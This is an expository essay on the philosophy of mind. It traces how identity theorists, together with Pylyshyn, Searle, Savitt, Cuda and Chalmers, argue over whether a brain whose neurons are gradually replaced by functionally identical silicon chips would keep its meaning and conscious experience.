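# Identity Theorists' Replies to the Gradual Replacement of Neurons by Silicon Chips

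## The identity theory and the argument from neuron replacement

The mind-brain identity theory is the view that conscious experiences are brain processes. On this view, a pain is identical to a certain kind of activity in the nervous system, just as lightning is identical to an electrical discharge. The theory took its modern form in the 1950s, and one of the best-known arguments against it uses a thought experiment in which surgeons replace a person's neurons, the signalling cells of the brain, one at a time with silicon chips. Each chip does exactly the job of the cell it replaces. When the surgeons finish, no neurons remain, yet the patient walks, talks and complains of headaches as before. If the patient's experience has also survived, experience cannot be a kind of neural activity, because there is no neural activity left.

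The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn published an early version of the neuron replacement argument in 1980. The most developed version is by the philosopher David Chalmers, who concludes from it that experience depends on how a brain is organized and not on what it is made of.

### What identity theorists claim

*Is Consciousness a Brain Process?* (Place, 1956) proposes as a scientific hypothesis that consciousness is a brain process. Place limited the hypothesis to sensations, mental images and the way things look and feel; he took believing and wanting to be dispositions to behave. His opponents argued that "pain" and "brain process" must name different things because they differ in meaning and people verify claims about them in quite different ways. Place answered with examples. A man's table may be an old packing case although nothing in the meaning of "table" implies it, and a cloud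 is a mass of droplets although nobody sees the droplets from the ground. He also asked when we can infer identity from correlation. Correlation alone is not enough, since the tides correlate with the phases of the moon and nobody thinks a tide is a phase of the moon. The scientific account must also explain the everyday observation, as it does for lightning, where moving electric charges produce the visual stimulation that leads people to report a flash.

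J. J. C. Smart, whom Place converted, made the claim stricter. In *Sensations and Brain Processes*, Smart (1959) said that he meant identity in the sense in which 7 is identical with the smallest prime greater than 5. His main motive was simplicity, since a dualist, who takes sensations to be something extra, needs special laws tying them to arrangements of billions of neurons, and Smart could not believe in such laws. He called the extra sensations "nomological danglers" ("nomological" means relating to laws of nature), a phrase he borrowed from Herbert Feigl. Feigl's *The "Mental" and the "Physical"* (1958, reissued 1967) had also defended an identity theory. Smart granted that no experiment could decide between his view and epiphenomenalism, the view that experience is a by-product with no effects.

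Christopher Hill's entry in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2019) describes the version of the identity theory that philosophers now discuss most, type physicalism or type identity theory, which holds that each kind of conscious experience is identical with a kind of neural state. Many opponents of this view accept the weaker token identity theory, on which every particular pain is a brain event but pains need not all be of the same neural kind. Hill regards the question as still open, but explains the main argument for type identity by comparison with Superman. Clark Kent is present when and only when Superman is, and the best explanation is that they are one man. Similarly, if pain occurs when and only when a certain pattern of brain activity occurs, identity explains the correlation, and without identity the correlation looks like a brute fact.

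Brian McLaughlin, a philosopher at Rutgers University, reasons the same way in an interview with Tony Sobrado, *The Nature of Subjective Experience* (2026). He argues that if neuroscientists found a neural state N that people are in exactly when they have an experience E, the most reasonable conclusion would be that N is E. He does not claim that they have found such strict correlations. People would still think of the one state in two ways, by attending to it from within and through neuroscientific theory, and they could not reason from either concept to the other. McLaughlin thinks this gap is between concepts, not in nature. Thomas Polger's *Natural Minds* (2004) is a book-length defence of type identity. David Papineau also identifies experiences with material properties, but he thinks nothing settles whether the property is a strictly physical one or a more structural one that silicon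 could share. The identity claim alone leaves both options open.

### Role and realizer

The identity theory's main physicalist rival is functionalism, and McLaughlin explains its central idea using solubility in water. To be soluble is to be in some state or other that makes a thing dissolve when placed in water. That pattern of cause and effect is the role, and whatever fills it in a given case is its realizer. Table salt fills the role by being sodium chloride, while sugar fills it with a different chemical make-up.

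Functionalists treat pain as they would a disposition such as solubility. On their view, to be in pain is to be in some state that bodily damage typically causes and that in turn makes one wince, complain and want the pain to stop. In humans a neural state fills this role, but in another creature or a machine a different state might. Identity theorists say that pain is the neural state. McLaughlin accepts functionalism about beliefs and desires but not about experiences. He thinks experiences are occurrences, which can trigger dispositions but are not dispositions themselves, and that people sort them by what it is like to have them.

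Some philosophers have combined functionalism with the identity theory. David Lewis and D. M. Armstrong defined experiences by their causal roles and then identified them with whatever physical states fill those roles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Mind/Brain Identity Theory* describes functionalism as a possible route to identity theory, and suggests that a defender could restrict the types, identifying human experiences with one kind of physical process and those of extraterrestrials with another. Such a restricted theory could allow for pain in silicon. The replacement argument targets the unrestricted theory, on which pain is N wherever it occurs.

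### What a chip has to copy

The phrase "does the same job" needs a definition, and Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, supplies one. ("Qualia" are the felt qualities of experience, such as how bright red looks.) To specify a functional organization is to specify:

1. a number of components;
2. for each component, a number of possible states;
3. a set of dependencies, which fix how each component's state depends on the previous states of all the components and on inputs, and how the outputs depend on the components' states.

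Nothing else about the components enters into it. A toy system shows how little is included. Suppose the system has two components, A and B, each of which can be on or off, with a button as input and a lamp as output. A is on at the next moment if someone is pressing the button now, and otherwise off. B changes its state at the next moment if A is on now, and otherwise stays as it is. The lamp is lit when B is on. A quick press therefore lights the lamp after a short delay, and another puts it out. An engineer could build this system in at least two ways.

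| In the specification | Built from relays | Built from water tanks |
|---|---|---|
| A is on | A's electrical contacts are closed | Tank A is full |
| B is on | B's electrical contacts are closed | Tank B is full |
| Input | The button sends a current to A | The button opens a tap into A |
| Output | B's contacts switch the lamp | A float in B switches the lamp |

As long as the wiring and the valves preserve the dependencies, the two devices have the same functional organization, and Chalmers would call them functional isomorphs. He adds that they must also be in corresponding states at the time, since a person's sleeping twin may have the same wiring but plainly does not have the same experiences.

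Whether two systems work in the same way depends on how finely one describes them, which philosophers call the grain of the description. An ordinary push-on, push-off switch would also light the lamp on one press and put it out on the next, so on a coarse description it does what the relays and the tanks do. On a finer description it does not, because it has no two parts related as A is to B, with the first changing the state of the second a moment later. For brains, Chalmers requires a grain fine enough to determine everything a person is disposed to do, and he thinks the level of single neurons is probably fine enough. If the glial cells, the brain's other main kind of cell, turn out to matter, the surgeons replace them too.

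According to Chalmers's principle of organizational invariance, any system with the same functional organization as a conscious system, at a fine enough grain, has qualitatively identical experiences.

### Where the two views collide

Suppose an identity theorist is right about pain. The conflict then follows in a few steps.

1. Pain is identical to N, a kind of activity in neurons.
2. So nothing is in pain unless it is in N.
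3. A silicon isomorph of a person in pain has no neurons, and so is not in N.
4. So the isomorph is not in pain, although it winces, complains and asks for aspirin.
5. If the laws of nature permit such an isomorph, they permit a being with the person's functional organization and without the person's pain.
6. Organizational invariance excludes any such being, and so it is false.

If the same reasoning applies to every kind of experience, the silicon isomorph has none of our experiences. To conclude that it feels nothing at all, which philosophers call absent qualia, an identity theorist must add that being conscious in any way is also a neural property. Otherwise the silicon brain might have some experience unlike any of ours. The difference matters little to the dispute with Chalmers, because invariance requires the isomorph to have exactly our experiences and so fails in either case.

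Chalmers reasons in the other direction, starting from the assumption that a fully silicon isomorph, which he names Robot, feels nothing. He then imagines a series of intermediate brains between his own and Robot's. In the first, one chip sits among the neurons, with small devices that convert electrical and chemical signals into digital ones and back. As neighbouring neurons are replaced, the chips exchange signals directly, until no biochemical mechanism plays an essential role. Somewhere in the series, experience must either fade gradually or vanish suddenly. Chalmers argues that both are hard to believe, so the assumption about Robot is probably wrong. He presents this as an argument from plausibility and says that an opponent can still resist it, though she must accept more implausible consequences than she might have expected.

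The argument concerns nomological possibility, which is possibility under the actual laws of nature. McLaughlin and Rose, in *On the Matter of Robot Minds*, give the example of a machine that sends information faster than light, which involves no contradiction but would break the laws of nature. An identity theorist cannot dismiss an argument about nomological possibility on the ground that laws connect distinct things and an identity is not a law, because identity is the more demanding relation. Saul Kripke showed why in 1971. If A is B, then whatever is true of B is true of A. B is necessarily identical with B, since everything is necessarily identical with itself, so A is necessarily identical with B. If pain is N, then, pain is N in every possible world, including every world with our laws, and a single creature possible under our laws that was in pain without N would refute the claim.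 Place and Smart had called their identity contingent, meaning that it only happens to be true. As Polger explains in *Are Sensations Still Brain Processes?*, Smart assumed that whatever is necessary can be known without investigation, and most identity theorists since Kripke have dropped both that assumption and the claim that the identity is contingent.

The point about laws also means that McLaughlin's reply to the zombie argument does not work against the replacement argument. He grants that zombies, imaginary beings physically identical to us that feel nothing, are coherently conceivable, but denies that they are possible. Chalmers does not infer his conclusion about replacement from what anyone can conceive. He asks what would happen to experience if someone carried out the replacement in the world as it is.

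An identity theorist can nevertheless accept invariance if no isomorph in another material is possible. Three claims are jointly inconsistent: that experiences are identical to states only neurons can have, that experience is invariant across isomorphs, and that the laws of nature allow a silicon isomorph of a conscious brain. Chalmers offers little support for the third claim. He writes that artificial limbs exist and that there seems to be no reason why an artificial neuron should be impossible in principle.

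Even if the argument establishes invariance, it does not establish functionalism. Functionalists hold that having an experience consists in having the right organization, whereas invariance is the weaker claim that our laws ensure the experience occurs wherever the organization does. Chalmers draws only the weaker conclusion because dimming or vanishing qualia are intelligible even if they never happen, and because the argument starts from the empirical fact that he, or some biological system, is conscious. He calls the result nonreductive functionalism and notes that it suits some dualists as well as some physicalists. A reader persuaded by the argument has therefore given up the neural identity theory without yet having a replacement. If she then takes the link between organization and experience to be a basic law, she brings back the danglers that Smart set out to avoid.

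### Ways to resist, and who takes them

Defenders of the identity theory can break off the argument at four places.

- They can accept that experience fades, and with it that Chalmers's half-replaced person, Joe, is wrong about how vivid his experience is.
- They can deny that reports track experience in such a brain, since, as Papineau, in *Could There Be A Science of Consciousness?*, observes, a silicon double would utter "I am in pain" whether or not it felt any.
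- They can deny that there is a definite fading stage, either because it is vague where experience gives out or because it goes all at once.
- They can deny that chips preserve function, in which case the series never reaches an isomorph.

None of these replies requires strict identity. Saad, in *In Search of A Biological Crux for AI Consciousness*, identifies a weaker thesis, the biological requirement, that being conscious requires having biological states, at least under the laws of nature. Anyone who accepts it has to resist Chalmers's conclusion about silicon, whether or not they accept the identity theory.

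Place, Smart, Feigl, McLaughlin and Polger are identity theorists in the strict sense, and so is Papineau, despite his reservation about which property is the right one. McLaughlin accordingly favours the view, in a note to his paper with Rose, that sentient silicon robots are impossible under any laws of nature. The philosopher John Searle is an ally, but his biological naturalism holds that brain processes cause consciousness, as well as that consciousness is a feature of the brain. For McLaughlin, to say that N gives rise to E presupposes that they are two things, since nothing gives rise to itself. Ned Block is closer to the strict theorists, because he expects qualia to turn out to be neuroscientific properties of some sort yet to be determined. The philosopher of biology Peter Godfrey-Smith and the neuroscientist Anil Seth are further from them, because they connect experience with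 the activity of living systems, including metabolism, and can do so without equating any particular experience with a particular neural state.

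## Pylyshyn's chips and Searle's first answer, 1980 to 1985

Pylyshyn used the replacement of neurons by chips to object to a claim about meaning. In September 1980 the journal *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published a long article by Searle, short commentaries by other researchers, including Pylyshyn, and Searle's response to them. Pylyshyn's thought experiment takes up two sentences of his commentary.

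### Searle's claim about causal powers

In *Minds, brains, and programs*, Searle (1980) attacked what he called strong AI, the claim that a computer running the right program literally understands things. He imagined himself locked in a room with a rule book in English that tells him which Chinese characters to send out in response to those that come in. If the rules are good enough, his answers look like a native speaker's. He does everything a computer does when it runs a program, yet he understands no Chinese, so running a program cannot be enough for understanding. The program fails to supply intentionality, the property that makes a word or thought about something, as "hamburger" is about hamburgers.

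Searle credited the brain's ability to produce intentionality to its "causal powers". He compared the brain to a mammary gland. A computer can simulate the chemistry of lactation, but nobody expects the simulation to produce milk. He concluded that a machine could think only if it had internal causal powers equivalent to those of a brain. He did not say which features of the brain give it these powers.

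### The patient whose words stop meaning anything

Pylyshyn (1980), in *The 'causal power' of machines*, began by pointing out that two systems with the same causal powers must have the same function, but that for Searle two systems with the same function may have different causal powers. He took Searle to tie these powers so closely to particular materials that only something made of protoplasm, or something very like it, could mean anything.

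He then imagined chips replacing more and more of the cells in your brain, each programmed to keep the input-output function of the cell it replaced. On Searle's view, he wrote, you would very probably go on speaking exactly as you do now, except that you would eventually "stop meaning anything by it". Other people would still hear words, but for you they would be noises that the circuits caused you to make.

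Suppose a woman asks her husband to buy milk the day before surgery replaces her neurons with silicon chips, and asks again the day after. She uses the same sentence both times, is equally annoyed when he forgets, and puts the milk in her tea when he remembers. On the view Pylyshyn attributes to Searle, she no longer means anything by the sentence after the surgery.

Pylyshyn called this view "rather astonishing" and gave several reasons for rejecting it. Milk is a substance defined by its chemistry, but nobody could find intentionality by titrating brain tissue. Whether Searle says the right stuff is cells, proteins or atoms, a machine made of the wrong stuff can simulate that level. A brain cell does not refer to anything, any more than a water pipe does. And the man in the Chinese room is made of the right stuff, yet he does not understand the symbols he handles.

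Some of these reasons are better than others. The example of the man in the room shows that the right material is not enough for understanding, which Searle never denied, but it leaves open whether that material is necessary. The point about levels assumes that simulating a level preserves whatever matters there, and Searle's milk example was meant to cast doubt on that assumption. Pylyshyn has a stronger point when he complains that Searle gave no argument that the ability to mean something depends on details too fine for a functional description to capture.

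None of this was about what the patient feels. Pylyshyn noted that information-processing theories in psychology had set felt qualities aside and dealt with, for example, the belief that one is in pain rather than the pain itself. He expected that people would one day be as justified in ascribing intentionality to robots as to each other, for reasons that had nothing to do with consciousness. McLaughlin, a functionalist about beliefs and desires but an identity theorist about experiences, could therefore agree with Pylyshyn about everything the patient means and still deny that she has a headache.

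Some arguments that the patient's words keep their meaning have no counterpart for her experiences. Pylyshyn mentions the theory, which he associates with Kripke and Hilary Putnam, that a symbol refers to something because of its causal connection with past events. If that theory is right, the patient's word "milk" is still about milk after the surgery, because she learned it around milk. It is much harder to believe that her headache hurts because of how she learned the word "headache".

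### Searle's answer: an empirical question

Searle replied that Pylyshyn had misstated his argument, which was not offered as a proof that a system of chips could not have intentionality. Strong AI implies that the chips must have it, and that water pipes or paper clips would too if they ran the same program. Searle denied only that running the program guarantees it. He wrote that whether silicon could duplicate the "electrochemical basis of intentionality" in the repair of a damaged brain was a testable empirical question. He thought water pipes would obviously fail, but he called that an empirical claim too.

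Searle kept to this position. In Scientific American in 1990 he wrote that nobody yet knew whether a thinking machine could be made of silicon chips or vacuum tubes. In a later letter to The New York Review of Books he denied ever holding that a computer would lack consciousness because it was made of transistors. He held only that any system that causes consciousness must have causal powers to do so at least equivalent to the brain's, and he hoped that this sounded tautological.

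The reply works against Pylyshyn's charge, because the charge depends on Searle predicting that the patient's words will lose their meaning, and he makes no such prediction. But it leaves "causal powers" with little content. If the phrase stands for whatever in a brain produces meaning, then requiring chips to have the same powers rules out no particular chip until somebody discovers what those powers are. Searle admitted in the same response that neither he nor, apparently, anyone else knew how the brain produces mental phenomena.

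He also did not say how anyone could carry out the test. Neuroscientists might find out which properties of neurons produce meaning and then look for those properties in the chips. But in ordinary brains the chemistry and the input-output functions always occur together, so studying those brains will not show which of the two produces meaning. The scientists would need a brain that had the functions without the chemistry. Pylyshyn's patient has such a brain, but talking to her will not settle the matter, because she talks in the same way whether or not her chips have the right powers. Searle's question is empirical in the sense that its answer depends on how nature works, but he described no observation that would answer it, and to that extent he postponed the challenge.

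A strict identity theorist cannot postpone the question as Searle did. She identifies pain with a neural activity, N, and can leave open only whether anything other than neurons can do N. Once she says that nothing else can, she has made the kind of prediction about pain that Searle declined to make about meaning.

### Savitt's demon

Another commentator in the 1980 issue, the philosopher John Haugeland, proposed a stranger case, which Searle describes in his response. A thin coating on a Chinese-speaking woman's neurons prevents them from firing, and a demon stimulates the neurons as if they had fired. Haugeland argued that the woman would still understand Chinese, although her neurons no longer had the right causal powers. The demon would have those powers, but he understands only English.

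Searle agreed that she would understand Chinese, but said that her neurons still had the right powers and merely needed some help. He remarked that if somebody had to massage his head to wake him in the morning, it would not follow that his brain lacked the capacity for consciousness. He added that, in general, a simulation that works at a low enough level to reproduce the causes, and not merely describe them, will also reproduce the effects.

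This rule applies more directly to Pylyshyn's chips than Searle's reply to Pylyshyn did. A single chip that delivers the right chemicals to the neighbouring cells reproduces the causes those cells respond to. Unless something inside the replaced cell mattered apart from its effects on other cells, the rule implies that the patient still means what she says. The rule is harder to apply late in the series, because most of the chips then exchange signals with other chips and few neurons remain for them to affect.

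Searle had also answered what he called the brain simulator reply, in which a defender of strong AI proposes a program that copies the actual sequence of neuron firings in a Chinese speaker's brain. He imagined a man who opens and closes valves in a network of water pipes, with each connection corresponding to a synapse, the junction between two neurons. Searle said that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese, because the system copies only the formal structure of the firings.

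The philosopher Steven Savitt discussed both cases in a short commentary, "Searle's demon and the brain simulator". Chalmers dates it to 1980, but the *Crossref Citations* list on the publisher's website places it in the second issue of 1982, three pages before a further reply by Searle. Chalmers includes it among the earlier discussions of gradual replacement, and a demon can replace neurons gradually just as chips can. He can do the work of one neuron, then of two, and so on until no neurons remain. Near the start, the demon does only a little of the brain's work, and by Searle's account of Haugeland's case the woman understands Chinese. By the end, the demon, who knows no Chinese, is keeping track of an entire pattern of firings, much as the man at the water pipes does, and by Searle's account nothing there understands Chinese.

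The demon series is harder for Searle to dismiss than Pylyshyn's case. He could say that Pylyshyn had attributed to him a prediction he hadn't made, but the verdicts at the two ends of the demon series are his own, or follow closely from what he wrote. Understanding therefore has to stop somewhere between them. His distinction between reproducing causes and describing them suggests where, since a demon who stimulates living neurons reproduces causes, and one who only records what the neurons would have done describes them. In the middle of the series, however, the demon does a good deal of both, and the distinction does not settle whether the woman understands what she is saying.

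### Cuda and neural chauvinism

Tom Cuda's "Against Neural Chauvinism" appeared in *Philosophical Studies* in 1985, and Chalmers lists it too among the earlier replacement scenarios. Ned Block had used "chauvinism" for theories that deny minds to systems that have them, and Pylyshyn had complained in 1980 of Searle's "anthropocentric chauvinism". A neural chauvinist holds that nothing without neurons has a mind. Searle avoided the replacement argument by leaving open the possibility of silicon minds, but an identity theorist who thinks that every mental state is a state only neurons can have is committed to neural chauvinism and cannot avoid the argument that way.

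Against such an opponent, the replacement argument has the same structure as Chalmers's later version, except that it is about the whole mind instead of experience. The patient has a mind before the surgery and, according to the chauvinist, none after it, so she must lose it either at a single step or over many steps.

Chalmers puts the number of neurons at 10<sup>11</sup>, so replacing them one at a time takes a hundred billion steps. If the patient's mental life ends at one step, the chauvinist has to explain why that cell mattered so much more than the one before it. The surgeons could begin at the front of the brain or at the back, and the cell whose removal ended the patient's mental life would probably be different each time, so no feature of the cell could explain the loss. If the loss happens over a stretch of steps, some of the people at the intermediate stages have only part of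 a mind but behave exactly like everyone else.

The argument refutes the chauvinist only if someone shows that both kinds of loss are unacceptable. A man can lose his hair one strand at a time and still end up bald. The argument also assumes that the replacements do the same job as the neurons. Still, it improves on Pylyshyn's version, in which he said only that meaning would "eventually" disappear. An opponent now has to say at what point the loss happens and what the patient is like before and after it.

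### How the question moved to experience

The 1980 commentaries already connected meaning with experience. Grover Maxwell, who defended a version of the identity theory, assumed that there is something it is like to have a thought about the world, and admitted that he was reading slightly more into Searle than Searle had said. Searle had written in 1979 that only beings capable of conscious states are capable of intentional states, though he did not know how to prove it. He also told the computer scientist Robert Wilensky that he could have made his argument about pains, tickles and anxiety, but had chosen understanding because supporters of strong AI thought their case was strongest there.

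Even if Searle was right in 1979 that meaning depends on consciousness, consciousness does not depend on meaning. A patient whose words had stopped meaning anything might still be in pain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* makes a similar point with a robot that might be as conscious as a dog without understanding any human language. Pylyshyn's commentary could not have refuted an identity theory of pain, even if every step in it was correct, because it did not address what the chips do to the pain.

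Chalmers turned to the replacement series because the debate about experience had reached a stand-off. Block had described the population of China organized so as to realize the functional organization of a brain, and had found it bizarre that this would produce a group mind. Searle had used a system of water pipes to similar effect. Chalmers replied that it is equally counterintuitive that a mass of neurons should produce consciousness, yet it does. Neither side could persuade the other by appealing to intuitions about such outlandish systems. The replacement series starts with an ordinary person, whose experience nobody in this debate disputes, and replaces her neurons one at a time.

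A partial loss of experience would be much stranger than a partial loss of meaning. People often use words they only half understand, so a patient whose grasp of "mortgage" was weakening would not be very mysterious. But a patient whose headache had nearly gone might still complain of a terrible one, sincerely and with no fault in her reasoning. In 1992 Searle considered several possible outcomes for a patient with a silicon brain, this time asking what would happen to her experience. In 1995 Chalmers built his case against absent qualia around Joe, whose experience has faded but who still describes it as vivid.

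## Searle's patient with a silicon brain, 1992

In 1992 Searle, in *The Rediscovery of the Mind*, asked readers to imagine that their brains were deteriorating and they were slowly going blind. Doctors plug silicon chips into the visual cortex, the part of the brain that handles sight, and to their amazement normal vision returns. The deterioration continues and the doctors keep adding chips, until chips have replaced the whole brain and the patient can hear them rattle when she shakes her head. Searle called the story an old chestnut and said he did not know who had used it first.

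### Three outcomes

In the first outcome, the patient's thoughts, memories and experiences continue as before. The chips have duplicated both the input-output functions of her brain and the mental life that normally lies between input and output.

In the second case, her experience shrinks as the chips go in, while observers see no change in her behavior. The doctors hold up a red object and ask what she sees. She wants to cry out, "I can't see anything. I'm going totally blind," but she hears her own voice, which she no longer controls, say there is a red object in front of her. At the limit of Searle's case, she has no conscious life at all and still seems perfectly well to everyone around her.

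In the third, her mental life stays intact while she gradually becomes totally paralyzed. The chips keep her heart and lungs going. She hears the doctors conclude that she is brain dead and that they might as well unplug the system, but she cannot tell them they are wrong.

Searle held that nobody could rule out the first two outcomes by reasoning alone. But he did not expect the first, because he thought it "empirically absurd" to suppose that silicon could duplicate all the causal powers of neurons. He had been less firm in his 1980 reply to Pylyshyn, where he left the question to experiment.

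Some readers have taken the second outcome as Searle's prediction. Özkural (2018), in *What Is It Like to Be a Brain Simulation?*, says Searle maintained that experience would gradually vanish. In his book, Searle dismissed the first outcome but did not say which of the other two he expected. He could also have expected the chips to fail, in which case the patient would go blind in the ordinary way and say so.

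### Consciousness without behavior, and behavior without consciousness

Searle used the three outcomes against philosophers who think that conscious states are logically or conceptually connected to outward behavior. Most of them, he wrote, also accept that brains cause conscious states. He argued that they cannot hold both views if they also accept that a brain's capacity to cause consciousness is conceptually distinct from its capacity to cause movement. He used the second outcome, in which behavior continues after mental life has gone, to illustrate that behavior is not sufficient for a mind, and the third, in which mental life continues after behavior has gone, to illustrate that it is not necessary. He called this the independence of consciousness and behavior.

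Chalmers can accept Searle's point as a claim about concepts, since he agrees that a person's experience could fade while their behavior stayed normal, without any contradiction. An identity theorist can welcome it, because she holds that a person with the right neural activity is in pain whether or not they wince.

But the three outcomes do not fully support Searle's conclusion that functional role and causal relations, as well as behavior, are irrelevant to the existence of conscious states. The paralyzed patient may lack only the connection to her muscles, with everything else in her head working normally. In the second outcome, Searle stipulated that the chips duplicate the input-output functions of "the whole central nervous system". That determines how the patient responds to what reaches her senses, but not what happens in between. The same is true of a companion story in the chapter,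 in which engineers build slightly conscious robots for a production line, learn that the robots are miserable, and design unconscious ones with the same input-output functions on different hardware. Chalmers's principle of organizational invariance applies to systems whose internal organization also matches.

If behavior is no sure guide, there must be another way to find out which outcome has occurred. Searle suggested looking for the causes of consciousness. Suppose neuroscientists found a feature x of the brain such that people lose consciousness whenever x is removed and regain it whenever x returns. An animal with x would then very probably be conscious, on the principle "same causes-same effects". This goes further than anything Searle had offered Pylyshyn, but it does not help with the silicon patient. He admitted that the method gives sufficient conditions for consciousness, not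 necessary ones. If the chips lack x, the method does not settle whether the patient is conscious, so the doctors still cannot tell the first outcome from the second.

### Why Chalmers finds no room for the patient's alarm

The second outcome would be very useful to an opponent of Chalmers. His argument relies on how odd it would be for a rational person to be badly wrong about her own experience, as Joe is when his experience fades and he never notices. Searle's patient knows that she is going blind but can no longer say so. If a half-replaced brain would be like hers, a person's experience could fade without her being wrong about it, and only her doctors would be deceived.

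Chalmers quoted the passage in 1995 and replied that such a system has no room for the patient's new beliefs. His reasoning is easiest to follow if we suppose the doctors have replaced the whole visual cortex, neuron by neuron, and are now holding up the red object.

1. Each chip sends its neighbours the signals that the old neuron would have sent.
2. The surviving neurons, including those involved in hearing, speech and emotion, therefore receive just what they would have received if the patient were healthy and looking at the object. They fire just as they would have fired then.
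3. In the healthy patient, that firing helped to support the calm belief that there was something red in front of her. Nothing in it corresponds to the belief that she can't see anything, the desire to cry out, or her amazement.
4. The chips do not supply these states either. Searle is imagining that silicon fails to produce a mental life, so he can hardly credit the silicon with her alarm.
5. That leaves the possibility that neurons and chips together produce an alarm that neither could produce alone. Chalmers calls this a "magical interaction effect", because it would leave no trace in any of the brain's processing.
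6. Unless beliefs can change when no process in the person has changed, which only a strong kind of dualist would allow, the patient is not alarmed.

Chalmers adds that the size of the change matters. Someone might just about believe that swapping neurons for chips could turn an experience of red into one of blue, but it is much harder to believe that it could turn a spectator's thought that this is a nice basketball game into the thought that she is stuck in a horror film. A law of nature with this effect would have to link the same pattern of activity to pleasure when neurons carry it out and to dismay when chips do, and he finds such a law hopelessly arbitrary.

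A defender of Searle would do best to attack the third step. The surviving neurons were only part of what supported the calm belief, and a part can support something different from the whole. Deleting "not" from a sentence, for example, leaves the other words unchanged but reverses the meaning. Perhaps the surviving activity, which used to be part of one belief, now amounts to another.

Even so, an arbitrary new belief would not be enough. Searle's patient correctly believes that her sight is failing and, fittingly, wants to tell the doctors, and she presumably keeps track of the loss as it gets worse. Her thoughts would have to follow the progress of the surgery even though no surviving neuron is responding to it. Removing a neuron could affect the survivors only by stopping its signals, and the chips send those signals in its place.

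Searle's description is appealing partly because he asked readers to imagine the surgery from the first-person point of view. A reader who does this imagines her sight failing while she keeps her ordinary ability to notice things, since she has that ability while she is imagining. But noticing is also something the brain does, and the story has to explain what the patient's brain is doing when she notices.

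### The quarrel over the word "notice"

In *Consciousness & the Philosophers*, a review of Chalmers's 1996 book, Searle (1997) said that Chalmers's argument begs the question. He asked readers to suppose that a robot behaves as if it were conscious but has nothing like the brain structure that consciousness requires. The robot would have the functional organization but no consciousness, and Searle wrote that nothing in Chalmers's argument shows this is impossible. However, Chalmers begins by supposing such a robot. His argument is about the brains between a person's and the robot's, and the review does not mention what those brains would experience.

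Searle gave a more careful version after Chalmers complained. In their exchange of letters in *Consciousness and the Philosophers* (Chalmers and Searle 1997), they disagreed about what it means to say that a subject would never notice the change in her experience. Searle thought Chalmers was using "notice" for the processes that lead to noticing behavior. He argued that a person might consciously notice a change without any difference in those processes, and that Chalmers had assumed this was impossible when he needed to prove it. Chalmers replied on his website that he had argued for the point and that Searle had not addressed the argument. His argument was that Searle's alternative needs a bizarre and arbitrary law linking physical states to the contents of beliefs.

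Searle's complaint is partly justified. When Chalmers writes that a difference in belief must be reflected in the "functioning" of a system, he comes close to assuming functionalism about belief, which Searle rejects. But the objection doesn't need that assumption. It still works if we replace "functioning" with "neural activity", because the activity of the surviving neurons has not changed either. Searle holds that brain processes cause conscious states, so he needs to explain which brain process causes the patient's amazement, given that every process still going on in her neurons also went on when she was healthy and calm.

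### What an identity theorist has to say instead

Even if Searle can't defend his description, an identity theorist might hope to adopt it. Whether she can depends on what she thinks beliefs, desires and emotions are.

If an identity theorist applies her theory to all mental states, amazement is the kind of neural activity that occurs in ordinary people when something astonishes them. Once chips have replaced the visual cortex, the patient's remaining neurons fire as they do in someone calmly looking at a red object. The neural activity of amazement is therefore absent, and the patient is not amazed. This follows from the identity theory without any of Chalmers's assumptions about functional organization.

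An identity theorist might instead, like McLaughlin, keep the theory only for experiences. The patient's belief that she sees something red is then whatever state fills the right causal role. The chips preserve these roles, so she still has that belief and still wants to answer the doctors politely. Again, no state of hers plays the causal role of a wish to scream.

On either view the trapped patient is impossible, provided the chips copy the neurons one by one, so the theorist must describe a patient who does not notice. On McLaughlin's view, she goes on believing that she sees bright red when she does not. On the other view, beliefs are neural states too, so hers disappear along with her neurons, and by the end of the series she has no opinion about her experience. Before then her beliefs may be partial or confused, but they do not include a clear and horrified awareness of what is happening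 to her.

Searle's other outcomes are no easier for a strict identity theorist to accept. On this theory, a patient whose skull contains only chips has no neural activity and so none of her old headaches, whether she moves normally, as in the first outcome, or lies paralyzed, as in the third. The theorist can agree that both outcomes are conceivable but has to deny that either is possible. That leaves the second outcome, without the patient's silent protest, and so the theorist faces the Fading Qualia Argument. Mogensen (2025), in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, takes this to be the strongest argument for the view that consciousness does not depend on a particular material.

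### A patient who really would be trapped

Searle's patient could feel alarm if the doctors let her visual cortex die and installed a separate computer, instead of copying the cortex neuron by neuron. The computer receives signals from her eyes and ears, works out what she would have said if she were well, and moves the muscles of her mouth and throat to say it. The doctors also cut the nerves from her brain to those muscles. When they hold up the red object, her surviving neurons receive nothing from the visual cortex and enter the same state as those of people who are going blind. She tries to cry out, but the computer makes her say that she sees a red object.

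An identity theorist can accept this case without difficulty, because the patient's horror is a neural state like anyone else's. In *The Conscious Mind* (1996), Chalmers accepted a very similar case, in which an operation crosses the connections for red and blue on their way into the central areas of a person's brain, then alters every outgoing connection so that his behavior stays the same. Chalmers doubted that anyone could do this, but imagined that if it worked, the person would notice the switch and feel as if "some jarring puppeteer" were interfering with his actions. He wrote that the person could have these extra beliefs because the central areas would be in different states.

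Searle's wording fits the computer version quite well, since he required only that the chips reproduce the input-output functions of the nervous system as a whole. On this reading, the second outcome shows, as he intended, that normal speech does not guarantee the thoughts that would normally lie behind it. This is a problem for a philosopher who defines thoughts by outward behavior. It does not threaten Chalmers, though, because the patient with the computer is not a functional isomorph of her former self. Her remaining brain has lost a great many of its inputs, and a second system produces her speech.

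The end point of Searle's second outcome also survives the objection about the patient's alarm, because by then she has no mental life and so no beliefs to accommodate. The objection leaves open whether a silicon brain could be conscious, but it removes one attractive account of how a person could gradually lose her mental life without ever being mistaken about her own experience.

### The paralyzed patient

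Chalmers deals with the third outcome in a note. The invariance principle applies only to systems with the same functional organization as a conscious one. If the chips leave the patient paralyzed, they have not duplicated her organization, so the principle does not apply to her.

Searle pointed out in 1992 that nobody needs silicon chips to imagine a fully conscious patient who is completely paralyzed. Surgeons could cut a person's motor nerves, and some patients with Guillain-Barré syndrome, a disorder of the nerves outside the brain and spinal cord, are already in this condition. He later used these patients against Chalmers in a review, saying that they are conscious even though their functional organization is wrong for consciousness. Chalmers replied that he had never claimed that people who function differently from the rest of us are unconscious. Searle then argued that the patients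 behave exactly like unconscious people and so have the same functional organization, even though they are conscious.

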